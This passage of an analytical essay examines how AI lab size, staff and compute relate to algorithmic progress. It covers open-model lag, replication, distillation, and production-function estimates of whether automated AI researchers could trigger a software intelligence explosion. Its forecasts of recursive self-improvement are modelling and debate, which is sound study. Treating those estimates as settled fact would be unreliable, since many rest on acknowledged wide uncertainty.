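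Four months is a low estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones. Under that estimate, an open model has caught up unless the closed model is significantly better. The lag rises to six months if the open model must have the higher score. Epoch AI also notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers aim more at public ones, and that leading labs sometimes withhold their strongest models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test about assembling IKEA furniture.

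The choice of index matters as much as these details. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) estimates that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 only 3.4 months after OpenAI released it. But on the Epoch Capabilities Index, GLM-5.2 scores below Gemini 3 Pro, which was already seven months old. A one-month change in the average lag is therefore too small to interpret, although a change of 10 or 19 months would have been obvious.

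The best open model at any moment is chosen from the models of many labs, so a single lab can fall behind while the group keeps up. DeepSeek seems to have fallen behind in this way. Its May 2025 version of R1 scored slightly below o1, which was then five months old. V3.2 scored just below the seven-and-a-half-month-old o3 in December, and V4-Pro scored just below the eight-and-a-half-month-old GPT-5 the following April. On these figures, DeepSeek took 11 months to make the same progress that the leaders had made in less than eight, which is about 70 per cent of their speed. The scores are uncertain enough that the true figure could be quite different. But if DeepSeek had made discoveries at a tenth of the leaders' rate and copied none of theirs, it would have progressed far more slowly than this, unless discoveries contributed little to progress.

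Open models may have improved more in usefulness than the scores suggest. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's revenue. A lab can fall behind the frontier and still become a serious competitor, because many customers don't need the best model.

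### Innovating, replicating and learning from rivals' models

*Keeping up with the GPTs*, from Epoch AI, considers how a lab with a tenth of its rivals' compute could keep up. The lab could innovate faster, replicate its rivals' innovations, or train on the outputs of their models. Any of these would close the gap only if it helped the lab with less compute more than it helped its rivals.

Poorer labs have a reason to look for risky methods that save compute, since a failed idea wastes less compute in a smaller training run. DeepSeek's innovations included a form of attention (the mechanism by which a model relates words to one another) that uses less compute, and a new method of reinforcement learning, which improves a model by rewarding good answers. But richer labs run more experiments and pay better. Junior researchers earn roughly $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, about twice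 as much as at DeepSeek even after adjusting for the cost of living.

Epoch AI also points out that OpenAI and Google developed modern transformer-based language models, the scaling laws that predict how performance improves with compute, and the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. This fits the prediction that larger labs progress proportionally faster, but three discoveries are too few to test it. If the two companies had run only half of the field's experiments, they would still have had about a one-in-eight chance of making all three discoveries by luck.

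Replication is easier than discovery because the first success shows that something can be done. After DeepMind unveiled AlphaFold 2, its program for predicting the shapes of proteins, a small academic team working from little public information got fairly close to its results within seven months. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, several labs followed with their own within months. Epoch AI has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced the idea in about two weeks.

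DeepSeek's R1 is the best-known of these successors. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 4 × 10^24 operations, compared with a speculative 4 × 10^25 for o1. This tenfold difference measures the compute used to train each model, not the compute used to find the method, so it is weak evidence of exceptional research taste. OpenAI had to discover that this kind of training was worthwhile, while DeepSeek started with good reason to believe it was.

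Suppose OpenAI tried 20 approaches before one worked, and its success let DeepSeek rule out all but four. DeepSeek's hit rate would be 1 in 4 instead of 1 in 20, even if its researchers were no better at choosing experiments. We don't know the real numbers for either lab, but a lab's hit rate rises whenever a rival's success shows which ideas are worth trying.

DeepSeek's progress over the following year is just as hard to attribute. Its V3 model scored 133 in December 2024, and V3.2 scored 146 a year later with only about a quarter more training compute, so bigger training runs explain little of the improvement. OpenAI's best score rose by 12 points over the same period, slightly less than DeepSeek's 13. But DeepSeek added reasoning, which OpenAI had found first, and may also have learned from rivals in other ways.

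One such way is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. MiniMax may have collected around 100 billion tokens, or pieces of text, from about 10 million exchanges. By comparison, DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens to distill R1 into smaller models.

Distillation works less well when the distilled model is smaller. R1 answered 79.8 per cent of problems correctly on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, got 72.6 per cent right, and one with 1.5 billion got 28.9 per cent. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that across broader sets of tests distillation can make up for a several-fold difference in compute, but not a tenfold one.

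Distillation copies what a model can do without revealing how its developer achieved it, so a lab may reach a high score but lack the discoveries it needs to improve further. But Epoch AI reports that MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so neither relies only on copying.

Labs can also buy better data from the same suppliers. One supplier, Surge AI, had revenue of over $1 billion, according to Epoch AI. If a supplier finds a better way to produce data and sells that data to several labs, they all improve without making the discovery themselves.

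### Why a steady lag reveals so little

Copying can hide differences in how much labs discover. Suppose a large lab makes 10 findings a year and a small one makes 1, and each learns of the other's findings after six months. Both labs then gain 11 findings a year, so the gap between them never grows, even though one discovers ten times as much as the other. The small lab is always missing the large lab's last 5 findings, while the large lab is missing only 0.5 of the small lab's on average, so the small lab stays 4.5 findings, or about five months, behind.

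In symbols, let the labs make *a* and *b* findings a year, and let each finding take a time *D* to spread. The lag is then

*D* × (*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b*)

We therefore can't work out the ratio of *a* to *b* from the lag unless we know how fast findings spread. Suppose the whole four-month lag between open and closed models comes from this process. If findings take 12 months to spread, the leader discovers twice as much as its followers. If they take 7 months, it discovers about 3.7 times as much, and if they take 5 months, 9 times as much, while at 4 months the followers discover nothing.

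The known replications took between two weeks and seven months, so all but the first of these ratios fit the evidence. The model also assumes that every finding eventually spreads and that labs can copy each other's findings equally easily. Closed labs probably copy faster, because open labs publish many of their methods while closed labs hide theirs. This would lengthen the followers' lag.

Economists have tried to measure spillovers between companies more directly. Epoch AI cites an estimate that if other companies working on similar technology spend 10 per cent more on research, a company's own market value rises by 2 to 3 per cent. Epoch AI doubts such an effect could make up for a tenfold difference in compute. But market value can fall when a rival uses a company's findings to compete with it, so the estimate may understate how much knowledge spreads.

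### How efficiently each company trains

If a lab makes its training more efficient through discoveries it keeps secret, its models should outperform others trained with the same compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) tested this on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It separated the effects of training compute, release date and developer on the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test covering many subjects.

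Mertens and colleagues found that training compute explained 80 to 90 per cent of the performance of the best models. The best model in the final months of their data used about 5,000 times as much training compute as the best in the first year, while progress shared by the whole field was worth only a 7.5-fold increase in compute. If this is typical, discoveries contribute little to the frontier, and a constant lag is weak evidence against the proportional prediction, as in the 15 per cent case above. But they left out reasoning models, and reasoning is how DeepSeek later improved so much without a much larger training run.

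The differences between companies were still large. Microsoft got as much from its compute as small developers would get from about 60 times as much, and for DeepSeek the figure was 2.3 times. These advantages didn't clearly depend on size. Developers of larger models seemed less efficient on average, but the estimate was too imprecise to be statistically significant. The published coefficients imply an advantage of about 10 times for OpenAI, but the true figure could be below 1 or above 100.

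Microsoft's advantage may not have come from its own discoveries. Its Phi models are small and rely heavily on synthetic data generated by larger models. Epoch AI cites them as an example of how such data can reduce the compute needed to reach a given score. An analysis that counts only the compute used to train the small model leaves out the compute behind the larger one and credits the savings to the lab that trained the small model.

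Mertens and colleagues also found large differences between models from the same company. After they adjusted for compute and release date, a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. Specialisation, data and luck could all contribute. With so much variation inside companies, a single model is poor evidence that its developer makes better or worse discoveries than others, so Grok 4 alone is not enough to conclude that xAI makes worse ones.

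### Where the known methods came from

Counting discoveries avoids some of these problems. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 innovations used to train two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each, he estimated how much computation the inventors' reported experiments used.

Many of the experiments were small. About half of the innovations would have been possible with no more computation than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, or with no more than eight H100 chips. Nine needed almost no computation because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation, which their inventors could test without training whole models. The transformer's inventors used a single machine with eight GPUs, fewer than the 64 that Sutskever mentioned.

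Barnett classified 29 of the innovations as coming from industry and 7 from academia. Universities have far less compute than companies, so their share of nearly a fifth suggests that discoveries depend on more than compute. But universities have many researchers, and Barnett couldn't include methods that closed labs keep secret. If large companies hide most of what they find, the academic share of all discoveries is much smaller.

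DeepSeek developed only 5 of the 17 innovations that Barnett's catalogue lists for DeepSeek-V3, and borrowed the rest. He thinks even that share is too high, because developers tend to cite their own work. The reported experiments behind those five used about a sixth as much compute as training V3. A lab without the largest data centres could run experiments on that scale, but published papers usually leave out the failures. If DeepSeek tried dozens of other ideas that didn't work, it used far more compute than the reported experiments did.

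Among innovations that took substantial computation to test, the amount needed rose about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues until 2028, a typical innovation of this kind will need about 10^24 operations, a quarter of what DeepSeek used to train R1. Smaller labs could still run experiments of that size, but only a few.

Even when everyone has the same methods, larger labs can benefit more from them. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small language models with older and newer methods. Near the scale of their experiments, all the progress since 2012 reduced the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about 20. When they extrapolated to the training compute typical of notable models in 2023, the factor was 3,360.

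Two changes accounted for 88 per cent of that larger gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. One was replacing an older type of network, the LSTM, with the transformer. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Google researchers published the transformer and DeepMind published the better balance, so small labs could use both, but only labs with large training runs could get the full benefit.

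On the scale where gains add, the large lab would seem to have made 2.7 times as much progress as the small one, even though both had exactly the same knowledge. The real ratio could be quite different, because Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated far beyond the networks they trained, the largest of which had only 29 million parameters. An outsider might wrongly conclude that the large lab had discovered more, and the same problem could affect any comparison of labs that train at different scales.

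They also found that the gains from different innovations overlap. At small scale, the newer methods together were 7.9 times as efficient as the old ones, whereas multiplying their individual gains predicted 21.7 times. On a log scale, that is two-thirds of the predicted gain. A lab that makes ten times as many such findings may therefore make less than ten times the progress, even if every experiment has the same chance of success and no findings leak to other labs.

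### Startups with little to show

People usually judge small labs by DeepSeek and a few others that released impressive models, but other startups have raised large sums and released little. Safe Superintelligence had $3 billion and no product in November 2025. Thinking Machines Lab, which Mira Murati founded in 2025 after leaving OpenAI, first offered a service for customising other developers' models.

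Neither company has a leading model, but that doesn't prove their research failed, and a company with no products has little reason to publish its results. Still, leaving such companies out could make small labs look more productive than they are. Comparing Pfizer with Progenics alone exaggerated the productivity of small drug companies in the same way.

Epoch AI's data also include five labs that released models in 2023 but had none near the top in 2026: Inflection AI, Baichuan, Stability AI, MosaicML and 01.AI. The best-scoring of those 2023 models, 01.AI's Yi-34B, scored 117 in November 2023, when GPT-4 had already scored 126. Some of the companies were bought or changed direction, so these aren't all failures of research. But comparing OpenAI only with the Chinese startups still competing in 2026 leaves out many of the small labs that didn't keep up.

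### What the record can distinguish

These records rule out the possibility that a large lab makes ten times as many discoveries, keeps them all to itself and depends on them for most of its progress, because its followers would then have fallen years behind. The records can't show which part of that description is wrong, since the lag would stay short if followers copied the discoveries, if labs made many of the same discoveries, or if discoveries contributed little to progress. They also can't show how much of a lab's success comes from taste, because a lab that hires a rival's researcher may gain better judgement, the rival's findings or both.

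Barnett catalogued 36 discoveries, and about thirty would be enough to cast doubt on the proportional prediction in the earlier race between one large lab and twenty small ones. A catalogue like this could test the prediction better if it also included each organisation's research compute and the number of experiments it ran, including those that failed.

Greater secrecy would also test whether followers keep up by copying. If leading labs stopped selling access to their best models and kept their staff from moving to rivals, their findings would take longer to spread. In the simple model of copying, doubling that delay would eventually increase a four-month lag to eight months. If followers instead make their own discoveries as fast as the leaders do, the lag would stay at four months.

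## How research output scales with headcount and compute

Large AI labs have both more staff and more compute than small ones, so comparing labs doesn't show the effect of adding only staff or only compute. Forecasts of automated research depend on these separate effects, because a lab could copy an AI researcher many thousands of times without gaining any chips for experiments. Economists distinguish the two effects with a production function, a formula for how much output a given mix of inputs produces.

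### When ideas get harder to find

Most economic models of AI research build on a formula that Charles Jones published in 1995. Let *A* be the efficiency of a lab's algorithms, so that doubling *A* halves the compute needed to train a given model. Let *R* be the lab's research input, such as its number of researchers or experiments. Then

growth rate of *A* = θ × *R*^λ ÷ *A*^β

Here θ is a constant that sets the overall pace. The parallelisation exponent λ measures how much doing more research at once speeds up progress. Doubling the input doubles the growth rate if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41 per cent if λ is 0.5. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve, and a β of 0 means they don't get harder.

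The proportional prediction requires a λ of 1 and a β of 0. Suppose both are 1, and two labs don't share their findings. The small lab starts out improving its algorithms by 10 per cent a year, and the large lab, with ten times the input, by 100 per cent. After ten years, the small lab's algorithms are twice as efficient as they were at the start, and the large lab's are eleven times as efficient. By then, the small lab is improving by 5 per cent a year and the large one by 9 per cent, so the large lab is improving less than twice as fast as the small one, down from ten times as fast at the start.

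If research input keeps growing at a steady rate, the efficiency of algorithms eventually grows at λ/β times that rate. Economists call λ/β the returns to research. With returns of 1, doubling the total research done so far doubles efficiency.

### Researchers and compute as separate inputs

Let *L* be the number of researchers and *K* the research compute. The simplest way to combine them is the Cobb-Douglas form, *R* = *K*^γ × *L*^(1−γ), where γ is the weight on compute. It implies that extra researchers always help, but each one adds less than the last if compute stays the same.

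A more general form allows for inputs that replace each other more or less easily:

*R* = (γ*K*^ρ + (1 − γ)*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily researchers can replace compute. When σ is 1, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. Above 1, a lab can make up for any shortage of compute with enough researchers. Below 1, fixed compute caps research output, however many researchers the lab adds.

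The table shows how many times research input rises when a lab grows. Researchers and compute have equal weight except in the fifth row.

| Assumption | 10 × researchers | 10 × compute | 10 × both | Unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0 (fixed proportions) | 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| σ = 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 10 | 2 |
| σ = 0.71 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 10 | 5.7 |
| σ = 1 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| σ = 1, compute weight 2/3 | 2.2 | 4.6 | 10 | no limit |
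| σ = 2.58 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 10 | no limit |

A lab that has ten times as much of both inputs gets ten times the research input in every row. So if large labs had more of both inputs in the same proportion, even a perfect comparison with small labs could not be used to estimate σ. These figures assume that λ is 1. If it were 0.7, the tenfold gain would shrink to fivefold and the 3.2-fold gain to 2.2-fold.

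The weight on compute is easier to estimate than σ. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that a lab that minimises its costs will divide its spending between the inputs in proportion to their weights. The paper cites an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If compute accounts for the rest, its weight is about two-thirds, and ten times the compute multiplies research by about 4.6. That is close to Sholto Douglas's guess of five, though many other combinations of weights and exponents would fit his guess equally well.

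### What pure chance implies

If discovery is pure luck and every finding adds to the others, the relevant research input is the number of experiments, and λ is 1. If only the best idea counts, λ is below 1, as we saw earlier. How much researchers and compute each contribute depends on what each experiment needs.

Suppose every experiment takes a tenth of a researcher's year and one unit of compute. A lab with 100 researchers and 1,000 units can run 1,000 experiments a year. If it hires 900 more researchers, it still runs 1,000, because it has no compute for additional experiments. If it buys 9,000 more units instead, it also runs 1,000, because nobody has time to set up more. It can run 10,000 only if it does both. This lab has a σ of 0, as in the first row of the table.

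If research were pure chance, extra researchers would help only by making more experiments possible. They can do this even when compute is fixed, by making each experiment smaller, finding bugs before a run starts or stopping hopeless runs early. Researchers with good judgement can also make up for limited compute by choosing better experiments. A high σ would therefore show that people can substitute for compute, but not whether they do it through judgement or careful engineering. A low σ wouldn't prove that research is luck, since brilliant researchers may still need compute to test their ideas.

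### Estimates from four AI labs

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ from the choices that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, a lab that wants to keep costs down will use more compute per person, and the increase will be larger the more easily compute can replace people. If that relative price falls by 1 per cent, compute per person should rise by about σ per cent.

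The estimate uses 27 observations, each covering one lab in one year, and allows for lasting differences between labs. It is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for uncertainty in the data. By this estimate, researchers and compute can easily substitute for each other.

Whitfill and Wu also estimated σ under the assumption that labs learn little from small experiments and need near-frontier ones, which take more compute as the largest models grow. They replaced research compute in the formula with research compute divided by the compute used to train the lab's models. The estimate was −0.10, with standard errors of 0.18 and 0.42. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, and at σ = 0 extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

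An invented example shows how the same history can support both answers. Suppose the price of compute halves relative to wages, and a lab responds by using six times as much compute per researcher. That looks like very easy substitution, with a σ of 2.58. But if the lab's main training run has also grown sixfold, each researcher has no more near-frontier experiments than before, and each experiment costs three times as much relative to wages. The lab didn't cut back on experiments per researcher despite the higher price, so it apparently couldn't replace them with people, and σ is 0.

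The choice between these versions reverses the forecast for automated research. Whitfill and Wu imagine an AI system that can fully replace a human researcher. More efficient algorithms let a lab run more copies of it on the same chips, and the copies then look for further improvements. In their model, what happens next depends on σ:

- If σ is above 1, the copies can carry research on their own, and progress keeps accelerating if λ is greater than β.
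- If σ is exactly 1, fixed compute slows them down, and λ times the weight on researchers must be greater than β.
- If σ is below 1, compute eventually caps research input, and progress accelerates only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find.

Whitfill and Wu consider the last condition implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers would then have been enough to cause explosive progress.

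They don't say which version is right. The data for the first are better, but if it were correct, adding training compute to the calculation shouldn't have changed the estimate, which fell from 2.58 to about 0. This counts against the first version, though the effects of the different quantities are hard to separate because there are 27 observations and several of the quantities rose together.

The data on research compute are the weakest part of the study. Whitfill and Wu had one reported figure, that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and they applied this ratio to every lab and year. The number of near-frontier experiments in their data therefore never changes, which they warn could make the second estimate badly wrong. For the same company and year, Cunningham and colleagues cite a split of 90 per cent of research and development compute for experiments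 and 10 per cent for final training runs. Taken at face value, that ratio of research to training compute is 27 times the one Whitfill and Wu used, though the two sources may define training differently. An error in the ratio would affect σ only if it changed over the years.

The first estimate may also be too high because labs learned over this decade that larger models work better, which gave them a reason to buy more compute at any given price. Chips were getting cheaper at the same time, so the calculation may attribute to lower prices purchases that labs made because of what they had learned about scaling.

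### How a lab could find out

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call Whitfill and Wu's findings "inconclusive". They suggest that labs randomly vary how many researchers and how much compute each team gets, then compare the teams' progress. This would remove the problem of labs buying more compute for reasons the data don't record. Because the experiment would be expensive, they also suggest using AI agents in place of human researchers, or asking managers how much more progress they would make if they doubled their researchers, their compute, or both.

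The survey is cheap, but doubling is too small a change to reveal much about σ. With equal weights, twice the researchers would raise research input by 33 per cent if σ were 0.5 and by 47 per cent if it were 2.58, and no manager could guess precisely enough to tell these apart. With ten times the researchers, research input would rise 1.8-fold at the lower value and 4.6-fold at the higher, so a randomised trial should vary the inputs by a large factor.

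Existing trials with AI agents weren't designed to separate the effect of headcount from that of compute. In the study by Hambardzumyan and colleagues, each extra GPU came with its own agent, so both inputs grew together. SkyPilot gave a single agent more GPUs, and the estimated ninefold speedup from 16 times the hardware implies that progress rose as roughly the 0.8 power of compute. But nobody tested 16 agents sharing a single GPU, which would have shown how much extra researchers achieve without extra compute.

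### When researchers can be copied

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) argues that automated research could accelerate even if a lab got no more chips. It estimates that a lab with enough compute to train a leading model could then use that compute to run hundreds of thousands of copies of the model, and probably millions within a few years. Early versions might need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's, so the first copies could do the work of a much smaller number of people.

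Suppose that research labour rises a thousandfold while compute for experiments stays the same. If σ is 0, research input doesn't rise at all. If σ is 0.71, it rises about fivefold. If σ is 1, it rises 32-fold when labour and compute have equal weights, or tenfold when compute has a weight of two-thirds. If σ is 2.58, as Whitfill and Wu estimate, it rises about 330-fold. These figures assume a λ of 1. If λ were 0.5, progress would speed up only 18-fold even at the highest estimate of σ.

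In practice, running the copies would also take compute away from experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite a July 2026 report by OpenAI that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. If a lab gave up half its experiments to run the copies, the tenfold gain in the example would fall to 6.3-fold.

Progress may not keep accelerating after a large jump in speed. Forethought illustrates this with AI researchers who each write one paper a month. One researcher needs two months to write the two papers that double efficiency, after which the same chips can run two researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, two researchers need three months to write the next six, and four researchers then need four and a half months to write 18. Progress slows down even though the workforce keeps doubling. But if each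 doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then about 1.1. If this pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would happen within eight months, so something outside the example would have to stop them.

The dividing line is a return to research of 1. Forethought estimated current returns at about 1 to 4, with high uncertainty, based on the histories of image recognition, chess programs and other software. It lowered the estimate to between 0.5 and 2 for a lab with fixed hardware, because researchers had growing amounts of compute throughout those histories.

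That correction may be too small. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, and Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates that staff at leading labs grows about 2.4-fold a year. If researchers were the only input, the returns would be about 1.3, enough for progress to accelerate. But compute for experiments has also roughly tripled each year. If compute has a weight of two-thirds, returns to both inputs together are about 1.1. If only the number of researchers grows, returns are a third of that, or 0.36, and progress slows down.

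A different error may make these estimates too low. They count only research inside AI companies, but labs also build on work done elsewhere. Residual networks, for example, came from research on images and are now standard in language models. If outside research has grown more slowly than the labs, total research input has grown more slowly than estimated, and each doubling of it has produced more progress. We don't know how large this effect is, but it would have to be very large to raise the estimate of 0.36 above 1.

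### Ways round a shortage of compute

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the Forethought report, defends its optimism in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025). He says economists' estimates of σ for other industries range from about 0.45 to 0.87. If researchers and compute are weighted equally, the maximum speedup from unlimited researchers ranges from 2 to 100 times, depending on σ. For US manufacturing, where σ is about 0.7, the maximum is about six times.

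Davidson finds the lower limits implausible. He argues that trillions of superintelligent researchers could surely speed up algorithmic progress more than tenfold by designing better experiments, running smaller ones and improving every part of the system. He also objects that the estimates come from places where the ratio of workers to equipment varied about twofold, while automation could change it by many orders of magnitude. He adds that a factory whose workforce suddenly doubles needs time to reorganise, whereas AI researchers who think very fast might do so within days.

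Davidson thinks σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute, most likely lies between 0.83 and 1 for AI research. He says the exact value within this range makes little difference until research labour has grown about 100,000-fold. But a thousandfold increase in labour already raises research input about tenfold if σ is 0.83 and 32-fold if it is 1. Davidson describes his essay as a quickly written best guess. He gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that efficiency could rise by a factor of 100,000 in under a year without more hardware.

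A little evidence supports his argument for better researchers rather than more of them. He cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster a lab would progress if all its researchers were as good as its best one instead of its median one. The median guess was six times. If that is right, and compute has a weight of two-thirds, the best researcher would have to be worth more than 200 median ones. Either researchers' taste varies enormously or it makes compute more productive. In the second case, treating a smarter researcher as several ordinary ones underestimates what automation could do.

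The history of AI also seems to support Davidson, since compute for experiments has grown far more than research labour. If σ were low, researchers should by now have far more compute than they can use, yet they keep asking for more. Davidson accepts this as an argument against a low σ for compute in general, but points out that it fails if labs need near-frontier experiments, because the number of those has hardly grown and may have fallen.

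The main disagreement is over whether research needs near-frontier experiments. Davidson notes that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so if such experiments were essential, progress should have slowed over the past decade. A commenter on his essay replies that an individual lab's compute may have kept pace with its training runs. A lab that used to spend $1 million on a model and now spends $100 million can still spend another $50 million on 500 experiments, each a thousandth of the size of the main run.

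Forethought argues that labs could learn more from small experiments than they do now. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. More efficient algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a lab with a fixed number of chips could run more of them. Some improvements, such as better prompts or better software for connecting a model to tools, hardly need large experiments.

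Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which this wouldn't be enough, because better algorithms help only up to a limit set by training compute. A lab with 10 units of training compute could improve its algorithms from level 5 to level 10 and double its models' capabilities, but further improvements would do nothing until it had more compute. Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the biggest gains since 2012 grew with scale fits this pattern. Cunningham and colleagues also mention another possible explanation, which is that labs may have found methods that work best at large scale because they were building ever larger models and had little reason to look for anything else. A lab whose compute had stopped growing would look for methods suited to the compute it had.

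Training time could also hold research back, because each new generation of AI researchers might take months to train. Forethought replies that a lab could use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training. If training became 30 times as efficient, the lab could train in a third of the time and still use ten times as much effective compute. Training time would then delay an acceleration rather than prevent it, but the lab would get less improvement from each generation.

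### Tasks that still need people

So far, each AI system has counted as some number of human researchers. Tadepalli objects that this makes quality and quantity interchangeable, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

He instead divides research into many tasks, some of which only people can do. Capability is the share of tasks AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on them per unit of compute. The tasks are complements, with a σ of 0.61, so the ones that still need people limit total output. By his formula, if AI could do half of all tasks, an unlimited supply of it would multiply research output about sixfold. If it could do 90 per cent, the limit would be about 370-fold.

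A small version of this may already exist at Anthropic. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, AI now writes so much of the company's code that human review has become the bottleneck.

Progress keeps accelerating in Tadepalli's model only if capability and efficiency both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks people still do become the bottleneck, and if only capability improves, a fixed amount of AI labour has to cover more and more tasks. He measures capability using METR's time horizons, which track how long a skilled person needs for the tasks AI can complete with a 50 per cent success rate. He estimates returns of 3.45 (0.60 to 8.22) for capability and 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52) for efficiency, and each needs to exceed 1. The uncertainty is so wide that both did in only 49 per cent of his simulations.

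Tadepalli says this isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion. Of the uncertainty he could trace to individual inputs, most came from how fast AI becomes more efficient. His sources' estimates of that rate range from about 10 per cent a year to more than threefold a year. Acceleration occurred in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of rates and in 85 per cent of those with the fastest fifth.

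He acknowledges that his model also leaves out compute for experiments. It therefore describes how far AI can replace human researchers, not what those researchers could achieve with a fixed number of machines. The efficiency returns of 1.07 compare progress only with staff growth. If compute for experiments should have a weight near two-thirds, the true figure for a lab with fixed hardware is well below 1.

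### What AI help has achieved so far

AI systems already do much of the work inside leading labs, so some of these effects should be starting to appear. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that it is working faster because it delegates a growing share of AI development to AI, though it says no system can yet design and build its own successor. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that each of its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Lines of code don't measure discoveries, and a lab can write eight times as much code without running eight times as many experiments.

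Anthropic has also rated how far AI has automated each of 378 kinds of research and development work, and weighted the ratings by the staff time spent on each. Tadepalli points out that Anthropic published only the overall shares, so outsiders can't see which tasks still need people. A reader of the blog run by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, raised the more basic objection that AI changes what work a company does. If engineers use AI to build internal tools they wouldn't have bothered with before, AI's share of the work rises even if research moves no faster.

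Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated that, for acceleration to become self-sustaining, each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make research about 15 per cent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI sped up engineering. Anthropic's staff later estimated that AI made them four times as productive. That is about 9 per cent a point, whereas reaching the 15 per cent threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

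Even 9 per cent is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and a researcher who works four times as fast doesn't get four times the compute. If researchers have a weight of one-third in research input, making them four times as productive raises that input only 1.6-fold, or about 3 per cent a point.

However, these are averages over more than a year, and the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones did. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing. They cite a comparison by Anthropic in which its Claude Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025. If that advantage holds in real research, AI could make more of a lab's experiments succeed, as well as helping its staff write code faster, and the lab would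 make more progress with the compute it already has.
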